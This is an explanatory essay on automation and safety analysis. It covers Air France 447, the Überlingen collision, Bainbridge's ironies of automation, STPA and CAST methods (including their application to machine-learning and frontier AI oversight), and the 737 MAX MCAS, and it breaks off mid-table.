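Reverting to an earlier version also removes whatever the newer one was meant to add. The update was designed to protect against in-flight loss of control, according to the headline of a FlightGlobal report that the engineers discussed. If so, Airbus introduced a new hazard while trying to reduce that risk.

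### Protection that acts on bad data

The redundant parts in these aircraft did much of what their designers intended. The 777's reference unit excluded each accelerometer when it failed, and the A330's computers filtered out two minutes of spikes before one got through. Both aircraft had problems when the software switched from one source of data to another. The 777 brought in a replacement sensor that had already failed, and the A330 returned from a stored value to a current one during a spike. If the French notice is right, the A320 was also in the middle of a switch. Testing each source separately would not reveal such problems, so engineers have to inject faults during the switch.

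Protective functions make false data more dangerous because they must be able to move the controls quickly, sometimes against the pilot's inputs. The A330's stall protection directly caused the injuries. On the 777, the automatic throttle added thrust to prevent low speed, which made the upset harder to manage. Removing such functions would probably make flying less safe, since real stalls kill people, although nobody can count the stalls that protection has prevented.

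A better approach is to require data sources to agree before the computer issues a large command. The A330 had two good readings that contradicted the false one, whereas the 737 MAX later let a single angle-of-attack sensor drive its trim. Comparing sources can still fail when a common cause corrupts several of them.

The computers can also turn off the protection when their data is no longer reliable. After the second pitch-down on the Qantas flight, the cockpit display showed that the flight controls had changed to a mode without the usual protections. The captain flew the rest of the way by hand, and the nose did not drop again. He had daylight and clear weather, and the standby instruments and the first officer's display still worked.

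## Air France 447 and the return of control to pilots

On 1 June 2009, less than eight months after the Qantas upset, ice blocked the speed probes of an Air France A330 flying over the Atlantic at night. Like the Qantas captain, the pilots had to fly by hand without the usual protections. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died.

### Four minutes and twenty-three seconds

Flight 447 was cruising towards Paris at 35,000 feet on autopilot, through a belt of storms near the equator. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 flying hours, less than half as many as his colleague.

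An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three heated probes, each supplying a separate speed calculation. At high altitude, ice crystals can collect inside a probe faster than the heater clears them. The measured speed then drops, usually for a minute or two. On Flight 447, the crystals affected all three probes within seconds, so the spare probes did not help.

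The false speeds also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. An A330's computers use a set of rules, called a control law, to convert a pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, they limit the angle of attack so that the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the measured speeds fell, the computers switched to alternate law, which has no such limit but has a stall warning, a synthetic voice followed by a cricket sound.

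Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in May 2011. The times in this table are counted from the autopilot's disconnection and come from the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

| Time | What the aircraft did | What the pilots could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled to the right | A warning sound and light, then false speeds |
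| 5 to 8 s | The nose rose as the pilot pulled back | Two bursts of the stall warning, each under a second |
| 13 to 20 s | The aircraft began to climb steeply | A changing list of messages about lost functions |
| 31 s | It was at about 37,000 feet and still climbing | A correct speed on the left display, 223 knots |
| 46 s | It approached a stall | A continuous stall warning, then probably shaking |
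| About 1 min | It neared its highest point, about 38,000 feet | Three speeds that agreed, at 185 knots |
| 1 min 40 s | It was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The speeds became invalid and the warning stopped |
| About 2 min 15 s | The pilot lowered the nose | The speeds came back, and so did the warning |
| 4 min 23 s | It hit the sea | Warnings that the ground was near |

The captain returned just before the stall warning stopped. By then the angle of attack was above 40 degrees, and no valid reading fell below 35 degrees for the rest of the flight.

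The original problem required little action from the pilots. BEA simulated the first part of the sequence and found that, without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but changed little in pitch or height. The speed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

### A warning that stopped during the stall

The A330's stall warning sounds when the angle of attack passes a threshold, which is lower at high speed. In cruise, the normal angle is about 1.5 degrees below that threshold. When ice blocked the probes, the computers calculated a low speed and raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. That cut short the first two warnings, which should have lasted several seconds.

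A different rule later stopped the stall warning. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so the computers treated their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. This prevented false warnings, but in the deep stall the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the computers accepted the angle readings again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he seems to have responded by pulling back on the stick, which stopped the warning again.

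This rule made the situation much harder for the captain to understand when he came back, but it did not cause the stall, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds. BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time he returned.

### What the design made hard

The computers had a check for blocked probes, and it worked, but the crew received no message that the speed readings were unreliable. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, and the list kept changing as new messages arrived. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, so the crew could have thought the danger was flying too fast.

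The aircraft gave the pilots few other clues that it was flying too slowly. The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, and the marker for the stall speed disappeared when the computers rejected the speed data. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot must pull back harder to hold height as speed falls, and so can feel a stall approaching. An A330 in alternate law doesn't provide that feedback. In the dark, the other co-pilot also had difficulty seeing how his colleague was moving the sidestick. He noticed the climb from the instruments and told his colleague several times to go down. His colleague lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

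The pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He could have mistaken the shaking for a sign of excessive speed, and an arrow on his display briefly indicated acceleration because an iced speed probe had just cleared. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous stall warning began, he said he had the impression they "have speed" and cut the engines to idle.

### What training had left out

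All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speeds in a simulator during the previous training season. In that exercise, the speeds drifted together at low altitude and no error messages appeared. Air France pilots told BEA that it caused little or no surprise. On Flight 447, the failure happened at high altitude and produced a stream of messages. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure, which was to turn off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust.

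The co-pilots' stall training had the same weakness. They had practised the approach to a stall at around 10,000 feet, early in their training on the smaller A320, and they knew the warning was coming. Refresher courses didn't repeat the exercise. Simulators couldn't reproduce a full stall because manufacturers had no flight data for one. The pilots also had no practice in flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the controls need gentler movements. Airbus's training manual described training to recover from unusual attitudes as superfluous, because the aircraft had protections.

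Design and training cannot be separated completely, because either a clear message or a more realistic exercise might have enabled the pilots to recognise the failure. The BEA found that the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities had discussed earlier cases of iced probes at length. They worked on replacing the probes and took the existence of a procedure as evidence that they had controlled the remaining risk, without noticing that crews weren't using it.

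BEA studied 13 earlier losses of reliable speed on A330s and the related A340s. It found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure, and four crews didn't identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and crews in such events often doubted it. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flying limits. The confusion on flight 447 was therefore fairly typical, but the prolonged climb was not. BEA could explain the first sharp pull on the stick as a startled reaction, perhaps to the altitude display falsely showing a loss of about 300 feet. It offered several possible explanations for the pulling that followed but didn't choose one.

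### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had described much of this problem 26 years earlier. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate.
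2. What remains is mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires physical skill and knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one.
4. It also requires a sense of what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to acquire. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.
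5. People take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload. They are likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.
6. Monitoring is no easier. People cannot watch for long when almost nothing happens, and they cannot check in real time decisions that a computer makes faster than they can.

She concluded that automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned on manual plants, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

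Flight 447 fits the steps about taking over better than the one about monitoring. A loud warning sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot announced almost at once that he had the controls. He then had 46 seconds to understand what was wrong before the continuous stall warning began, while flying by hand in conditions he had never practised.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators of automated processes control them by hand for part of each shift, or giving operators simulator practice if that was impractical. Since nobody can simulate unknown faults, she wanted simulator practice to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. She thought designers should not build a process that could fail within seconds if they could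 not make a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of how well engineers had resolved these problems, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Mode confusion and complacency

Automation also creates errors that a purely manual system does not. Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in or what it will do next. Complacency means monitoring an automatic system too little because it has usually worked. Relying on a system that almost never fails is a natural response to experience, although the word "complacency" sounds like a criticism of character.

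Mode confusion may have contributed to the crash of flight 447. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display, shows the pilot which way to steer. The crossbars disappeared when the speed readings became unreliable, but the system stayed on, so they came back whenever two readings agreed. Before the failure, they had guided the aircraft to hold its cruising height. When they returned for about ten seconds during the climb, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and later 1,400. Small text at the top of the display showed the new mode, but neither pilot called it out. BEA thought the pilot had probably followed the bars, perhaps believing they would keep him at his cruising height.

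The loss of Asiana Airlines flight 214 is a clearer example. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in good weather, higher than it should have been. The pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, in which the autopilot moves the aircraft to a preset altitude. The crew had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

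That put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to maintain speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it stayed on but no longer moved the thrust levers. The aircraft slowed from its target of 137 knots to about 103, and its tail struck the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot had expected the autothrottle to prevent the speed from falling too low. The 777 had a function that could do this, but it did not work in HOLD mode. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, and their late decision to abandon it. It also cited the complexity of the automation and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described it as contributing factors. Complacency may help explain why the three pilots in the cockpit did not react to the falling speed in time, since pilots have less need to check the speed when the autothrottle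 is working.

### How much attention and skill do people lose?

Bainbridge's claim about monitoring is based on vigilance experiments by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. In the best known, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and pressed a key when it made a double step. The pointer made 12 double steps in each half hour of a two-hour session. People missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half hour and a little over a quarter in each later one.

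Bainbridge wrote that people cannot maintain effective attention in such conditions for more than about half an hour. The results are less extreme, because people still noticed nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end. But they missed about a quarter, which is far too many if a person is the only safeguard. Operators of reliable systems, including the safety drivers of automated cars, may also wait much longer than a few minutes for something to happen, so their performance could be worse.

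Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested skill loss more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

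This result suggests that Bainbridge was right about knowledge but may have overstated the loss of physical skill, at least among pilots who had learned it thoroughly. Extra hours of ordinary hand-flying might therefore help a crew like flight 447's less than practice at diagnosing unexpected failures. However, the sample was small, and pilots in a simulator know they are being tested.

### Safer aircraft, harder emergencies

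The main evidence against a pessimistic reading of Bainbridge is the accident record. The rate of fatal accidents per flight on airline jets is at most a tenth of what it was in the early 1960s. Airbus's statistics also show lower rates for each new generation of jets, and the lowest for jets with electronic flight controls and protections like the A330's. Automation explains only part of the improvement, because engines, weather radar, ground-proximity warnings, air traffic control and pilot training also got better over the same period. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

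Both claims can be true. Suppose crews of an older aircraft face a dangerous problem once in 10,000 flights and mishandle one in 100 of them, which gives one accident per million flights. Automation reduces such problems to one in 200,000 flights, but crews are now five times as likely to mishandle each one. The accident rate falls to one in four million flights, even though each problem is now more dangerous. If the crews had kept their old skill, the rate would be one in 20 million.

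These numbers are invented, but they show how Bainbridge's argument can hold while the accident rate falls, and why it is not a reason to remove the autopilot. They also show how much a manufacturer could still gain by making emergencies easier to handle.

Hazard assessments pose a difficulty for certification because they often count the pilots' response as a safeguard. BEA found that the safety model behind the A330's stall warning relied on crews reacting within a few seconds, using skills they had seldom practised since basic training. Regulators assumed that crews would be suitably trained, but had no defined method for checking whether a training programme was adequate. The 13 earlier events provided such a check for unreliable airspeed, since they showed what crews did when the failure surprised them.

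## The Überlingen collision and how accidents are analysed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had received two clear instructions that contradicted each other, unlike the crew of flight 447 seven years later, who had too little information about what their aircraft was doing. Investigators found no technical defect on either aircraft that might have contributed to the collision. The causes investigators find depend partly on the questions they ask, and those questions differ between methods of accident analysis.

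### One controller and two workstations

The Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The Boeing had left Bergamo in Italy for Brussels with only its two pilots. Germany had delegated control of the airspace to a centre in Zurich run by the Swiss company Skyguide. The main account of the accident is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

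Two controllers were on duty that night. At about 21:15 UTC (23:15 local time), one of them went to rest in a lounge. No official procedure allowed this, but managers had tolerated it for years. The other controller did both jobs, with an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic.

Technicians had just begun work on the centre's systems. They switched the radar to a fallback mode, in which the controller's screen no longer showed an alert when two aircraft were about to come too close. That alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. At 21:23 they also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system then developed a fault. Neither controller had read the written instructions for the work, which did not explain these effects.

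A delayed Airbus then needed guidance into nearby Friedrichshafen airport. The controller handled it from the next workstation, on a different radio frequency, rolling his chair between the two workstations. He tried seven times to phone the airport. Meanwhile, the Tupolev and the Boeing were approaching each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert at 21:33:24 and tried 11 times to phone Zurich, without success.

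The Zurich controller had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend if a normal descent was to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. He told them at 21:34:49, a minute too late.

### "Climb" and "descend"

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers and ground equipment. It receives altitude data from the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how soon each will reach its closest point. At cruising height, it warns of traffic about 48 seconds before that point and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, at about 35 seconds. The two aircraft's computers coordinate these advisories, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots must start the manoeuvre by hand within five seconds.

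| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | As he finishes, TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing, and both aircraft begin to descend |
| 33 | A co-pilot in the Tupolev points out the "climb" advisory, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
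| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and soon afterwards tells the crew that the other aircraft is to their right, when it is to their left |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent, but the controller is dealing with the Airbus and doesn't hear them |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

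Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. Simulations by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent would have taken it about 1,100 feet below the Boeing, slightly more than the normal vertical separation of 1,000 feet.

TCAS could also reverse its advisories if a crew went the wrong way. To avoid frequent reversals, which might have made pilots trust it less, it did so only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended almost together and never met the conditions for a reversal. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have produced one in this case. Eurocontrol found that the reversal would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

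### Investigating without blame

The BFU investigated under rules set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. According to ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Safety investigators therefore try to find out what to change and leave any question of who broke a duty to the courts. This separation also makes it easier for witnesses to admit mistakes.

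Investigators from Bahrain, Russia, Switzerland and the United States took part in the Überlingen investigation. According to ICAO's *Fact Sheet Accident Investigation*, the investigating country must publish its final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. The Überlingen report took almost two years.

Naming causes can still sound like assigning blame. The BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. The systemic causes it identified were contradictory rules about TCAS, a failure to keep all the workstations staffed at night, and managers' tolerance of the rest arrangement. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide received the most criticism and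 accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

### A chain of events and failed barriers

The traditional way to analyse an accident is to arrange the events in a chain and look for links that someone could have broken. The British psychologist James Reason added the system's defences to this analysis. In his "Swiss cheese" model, each defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a controller's late instruction. Others are latent conditions, which are weaknesses that managers or designers may have left in place years earlier.

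An analyst using this model might describe the collision as follows. The recommendations are illustrations, not the BFU's own.

| Defence | Why it did not work | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead | One person was doing two jobs, and the paper strips for the two flights did not show that their routes crossed | Keep two controllers at work all night |
| Visual conflict alert | The fallback mode had removed it | Add staff whenever the alert is off |
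| A call from Karlsruhe | Zurich had switched off the direct lines without telling its neighbours | Agree on another line before the work starts |
| The controller's watch on the radar | The Airbus and the telephone had his attention | Don't let one person run two workstations |
| TCAS | The Tupolev's crew followed the controller | Train crews to obey TCAS |
| The pilots' eyesight | In the dark, they could not judge the other aircraft's height or path well enough | Don't rely on eyesight at night |

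This analysis is quick, each line leads to something practical, and it covers more than the people closest to the accident. In *STPA Day 2*, Thomas (2015) warns of "root cause seduction", the comforting belief that an accident has one cause, usually an operator's error or a broken part. Thomas says that fixing only that cause leads to the same accident again. Looking for Reason's latent conditions guards against this, because the investigator must also examine the rest arrangement and the managers who allowed it.

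The model is less helpful for showing how defences are connected. At Zurich, one maintenance job removed both the alert and the telephone lines, and one staffing practice weakened both planning and radar monitoring. Defences that looked separate shared a cause of failure, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did.

The barrier picture also leaves out the possibility that an extra defence can do harm. It shows the controller and TCAS as separate slices, but on this night they worked against each other. The controller's instruction to descend was late but would still have separated the aircraft. They collided because TCAS had told the Boeing to descend too.

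### The accident as a problem of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a machine. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), each controller acts on a process model, its picture of what it controls, and accidents often occur when that picture is wrong. CAST is the method for applying STAMP to past accidents.

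The analyst first states the hazard, here two aircraft flying too close together. The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands sent down and the feedback sent back. In simplified form, it has these links:

- ICAO and national authorities set rules for airlines, equipment makers and air traffic companies, and receive reports from them.
- Skyguide's managers set staffing and procedures for controllers. Airlines give their crews manuals and training.
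- The controller sends instructions to crews by radio, and receives their reports and a radar picture.
- TCAS issues advisories to its own crew, and receives data from the other aircraft's transponder.
- The crews fly the aircraft.

The analyst then asks what each controller knew and why its action made sense at the time.

| Controller | What it had to go on | Why the action made sense | What was missing |
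|---|---|---|---|
| The Zurich controller | Two aircraft at the same height, on a radar picture renewed every 12 seconds | Sending one aircraft down is a normal remedy, and he saw the Tupolev start to descend | Any sign of the TCAS advisories |
| The Tupolev's captain | An instruction that came first and was then repeated, and a contrary advisory | His manual described controllers' instructions as a main means of avoiding collisions | Simulator practice with TCAS, and a clear rule of priority |
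| The Boeing's captain | A TCAS advisory to descend | His training told him to follow it immediately | Confirmation that the other aircraft was climbing |
| TCAS | Both aircraft's heights and rates of descent | The original advisories would have worked if both crews had followed them | Information about the controller's instruction |
| Skyguide's managers | Light traffic at night | The arrangement let controllers rest | A check on whether one person could cope during the maintenance |

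The Boeing's crew could hear the controller's instructions to the Tupolev. But the co-pilot had gone to the lavatory, so the captain was alone at the controls for the first 14 seconds after the advisory.

### The missing coordination

The control structure shows two controllers above the Tupolev's crew, one human and one automatic, with no direct link between them. ICAO's procedures told controllers not to interfere once a pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but this depended on the pilot's report arriving in time. The Boeing's crew did not report theirs until 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. The Zurich radar did not show that the Boeing was descending until 28 seconds after the advisory, eight seconds before the collision. The TCAS equipment included a link that could automatically report advisories to the ground,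 but nobody had activated it.

The rules for crews did not make up for the missing link. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, but also said that crews must follow its advisories without delay. The Tupolev's manual gave controllers' instructions a leading role in preventing collisions, yet prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. That prohibition was clear, but the captain had to apply it within seconds while a controller was telling him to do the opposite of what TCAS advised.

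A CAST analysis of these facts might lead to the following recommendations:

- Adopt one worldwide rule that a TCAS advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, put it in every manual and have crews practise it in simulators.
- Show TCAS advisories automatically on the controller's screen.
- Allow TCAS to reverse its advisories sooner when one crew goes the wrong way.
- Before any maintenance, have managers assess the combined effect on staffing, radar and telephones.

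Some of these overlap with the barrier recommendations. The conclusion from the barrier analysis is that crews need training to obey TCAS. An analyst using CAST also asks why obeying the controller seemed right and how the controller could have known about the advisory. The proposed link to the controller's screen comes from the second question. Even with that link, the controller might have missed the message, because he was looking at another aircraft during the critical seconds.

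Investigators can reach these findings without CAST. The BFU had done most of its work before Leveson published STAMP in 2004, yet it identified the contradictory rules and examined the procedures for reporting advisories. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, rebuilt the timeline from the viewpoints of the two crews and the controller, which is also a step in CAST. The advantage of a set method is that less experienced teams have to ask these questions too. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists CAST among four systems methods that researchers have widely used since 2000, so analysts also have other methods for looking beyond the front line.

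### Using the same idea before an accident

STPA applies the same model to a system that has not yet had an accident. Analysts can begin while the design is still easy to change. It has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard into a constraint. Here the loss is people's deaths, the hazard is two aircraft too close together, and the constraint is that aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart.
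2. Model the control structure, as in CAST.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some situation.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about, or how a safe command could fail to have its effect.

In the third step, the analysts check each command against four ways it could be unsafe. The following table shows this check for the two commands at Überlingen.

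| How the command is unsafe | "Climb", from TCAS | "Descend", from the controller |
|---|---|---|
| It is needed but not given | TCAS does not reverse its advisory to "climb" for an aircraft when both are descending | The controller leaves two aircraft at the same height on crossing routes |
| It is given when it is dangerous | TCAS sends an aircraft up into the path of a third | The controller sends one aircraft down while TCAS is sending the other down |
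| It comes too early or too late | "Climb" comes too late for the crew to gain enough height | "Descend" comes too late to keep the required distance |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The advisory ends before the aircraft have passed each other | The aircraft descends past its new level into traffic below |

Three of these eight entries describe the events of 1 July 2002. TCAS did not reverse the Boeing's advisory, and the controller's instruction came late and conflicted with TCAS.

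In the fourth step, the analysts look for causes. The controller might tell an aircraft to descend at the wrong moment because he doesn't know about the advisory. A crew's report might be late, or he might be listening to another frequency. The analysts would write a requirement for each scenario, such as an automatic message to his screen. They would also consider why a crew might not follow a correct "climb" advisory, which would lead to requirements for manuals and training. They would then repeat the analysis, because a new message could create new hazards, for example by prompting a controller to intervene when he should stay silent.

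Such a table is easy to fill in after the accident, but Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had already considered this conflict in 1998. Their training leaflet told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction contradicted it. The main problem was that this guidance had not reached every crew. STPA could have helped by including authorities and airlines in the control structure, but someone would still have needed the power to make them all adopt the same rule.

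### How well does STPA work?

In failure mode and effects analysis, an older method, analysts take each component in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. In a hazard and operability study, another older method, they look for deviations from the intended operation, such as too much flow or none. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) presents STPA as a way to fill the gaps that such methods leave, particularly where people and organisations contribute to the risk.

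The same paper reports a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of one service. They found defects whose discovery at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that estimate is right, the study achieved a lot with little work. But the estimate was made after the incidents, and the study doesn't show what the same engineers would have found with another method. A fair comparison would give equally skilled teams the same design and the same number of hours, then check their lists against the problems that later occurred. It would also count false alarms, because a team can always lengthen its list by adding less plausible hazards.

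The most common objection to STPA is the amount of work it takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which uses the method for software with machine-learned parts, calls it labour-intensive and says it needs experts. The two commands at Überlingen give eight entries. A system with 50 commands would give 200, and five scenarios for each entry would give analysts 1,000 to consider. They can reduce the work by starting with the worst losses, but this leaves the rest for later.

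The results also depend on the analysts. If they leave TCAS out of the control structure, no later step will reveal its conflict with the controller. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for the fourth step. Thomas reports that it makes the analysis more rigorous and repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, but its extra steps and rules take longer to teach. He helped develop the method, so he is not an independent judge of it. The improvement he reports also suggests that the older procedure left more to the individual analyst.

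Finally, STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson replies that nobody has a sound basis for assigning them to software errors. This is persuasive for the conflict between TCAS and the controller, which involved no component with a measurable failure rate. But an aircraft maker must still show that a worn relay won't cause a catastrophe too often, and for that it needs a fault tree. Managers with a thousand scenarios also need to know which to deal with first. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, adds optional extensions to the method and covers risk priority numbers, which are scores used for ranking. These scores help to order the work, but they usually rest on judgement and are not measured rates.

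### Trials on machine-learning systems

A machine learning model's behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Developers usually test a model by giving it inputs and checking its outputs. Researchers have begun to use STPA to look for hazards in the rest of the system, including the people who build, operate and supervise the model.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed earlier work and found that most studies considered only what happens after a system enters service. Its own version, DeepSTPA, also treats each stage of development as a control loop, starting with data handling, and examines the model down to its layers. One case study was an automatic emergency braking system that had learned by trial and error. Suppose the team behind such a system collects data only in dry weather. A model tested on the same kind of data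 could score well and still brake too late on a wet road. Someone analysing only the finished car might blame the model, but analysing its development could lead to a requirement for whoever collects the data.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani et al., 2024) presents PHASE, a guide that adapts the four steps for systems based on machine learning. It mainly widens the range of losses, because these systems can cause many harms besides death and property damage. For instance, if a program that sorts job applications rejects qualified people, the loss is unfair treatment. The control structure would include the recruiters who act on the program's scores and any route by which applicants can complain. Testing the program's accuracy would not show whether complaints reach anyone who can correct it.

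More recent work applies STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that hazards can come from events and interactions in the system around a model, which analysts can study even though much of the model's internal workings remains unclear. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do.

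Testing the model by itself could easily miss that hazard. Suppose a company tests a model, sets its supervision accordingly, and later lets the same model run for days with access to more tools. The model would still get the same results on the original tests, but the supervision would no longer be adequate. An analyst using STPA can expose the gap by asking who decides to extend the model's access and how its supervisors find out.

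These examples show which hazards the method can identify, but identifying a hazard is weaker evidence of the method's value than catching a problem before it does harm. A stronger trial would compare the analysts' list with what the developers' tests had already found, and then with what went wrong in use. The constraint on safeguards is also much easier to write than to meet, because developers must know what a model can do at every moment it is running.

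## The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed minutes after take-off, killing 346 people. On both flights, a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated a high angle of attack. The software worked as specified. The manuals given to the pilots in the first crash did not describe MCAS, whereas the crews at Überlingen knew that both a controller and an automatic system could give them instructions.

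### What MCAS sensed and commanded

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned casings. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found early in the design that the engines and casings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. A pilot who raises the nose towards a stall should feel the control column getting heavier, but this push would have made it lighter. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which countered the push by moving the stabiliser on the tail. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) states that the aim was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

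As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked as follows:

1. It could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the angle passed a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
3. When the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
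4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the angle still seemed high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

When an aircraft is actually close to a stall, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and MCAS stops. A faulty sensor keeps indicating a high angle wherever the nose points, so MCAS never receives the lower reading that would stop it. The FAA (2020) found that releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, so a pilot who corrected the trim, as any pilot would, also allowed it to push the nose down again.

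Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. If MCAS moves it 2.5 degrees and the pilot winds back only 1.5, the stabiliser is 4 degrees from where it should be after four rounds. The pilots can still pull on the column, which moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. But the FAA found that several MCAS commands could put the aircraft too far out of trim for the elevators alone to counter. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped any automatic nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing made it bypass that safeguard.

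### Three crews with the same fault

The left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and nobody detected the error when it was installed. A different crew flew the aircraft on the flight before the accident, so three crews, including the Ethiopian Airlines crew, had to deal with a false reading.

| | Lion Air, the flight before | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
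|---|---|---|---|
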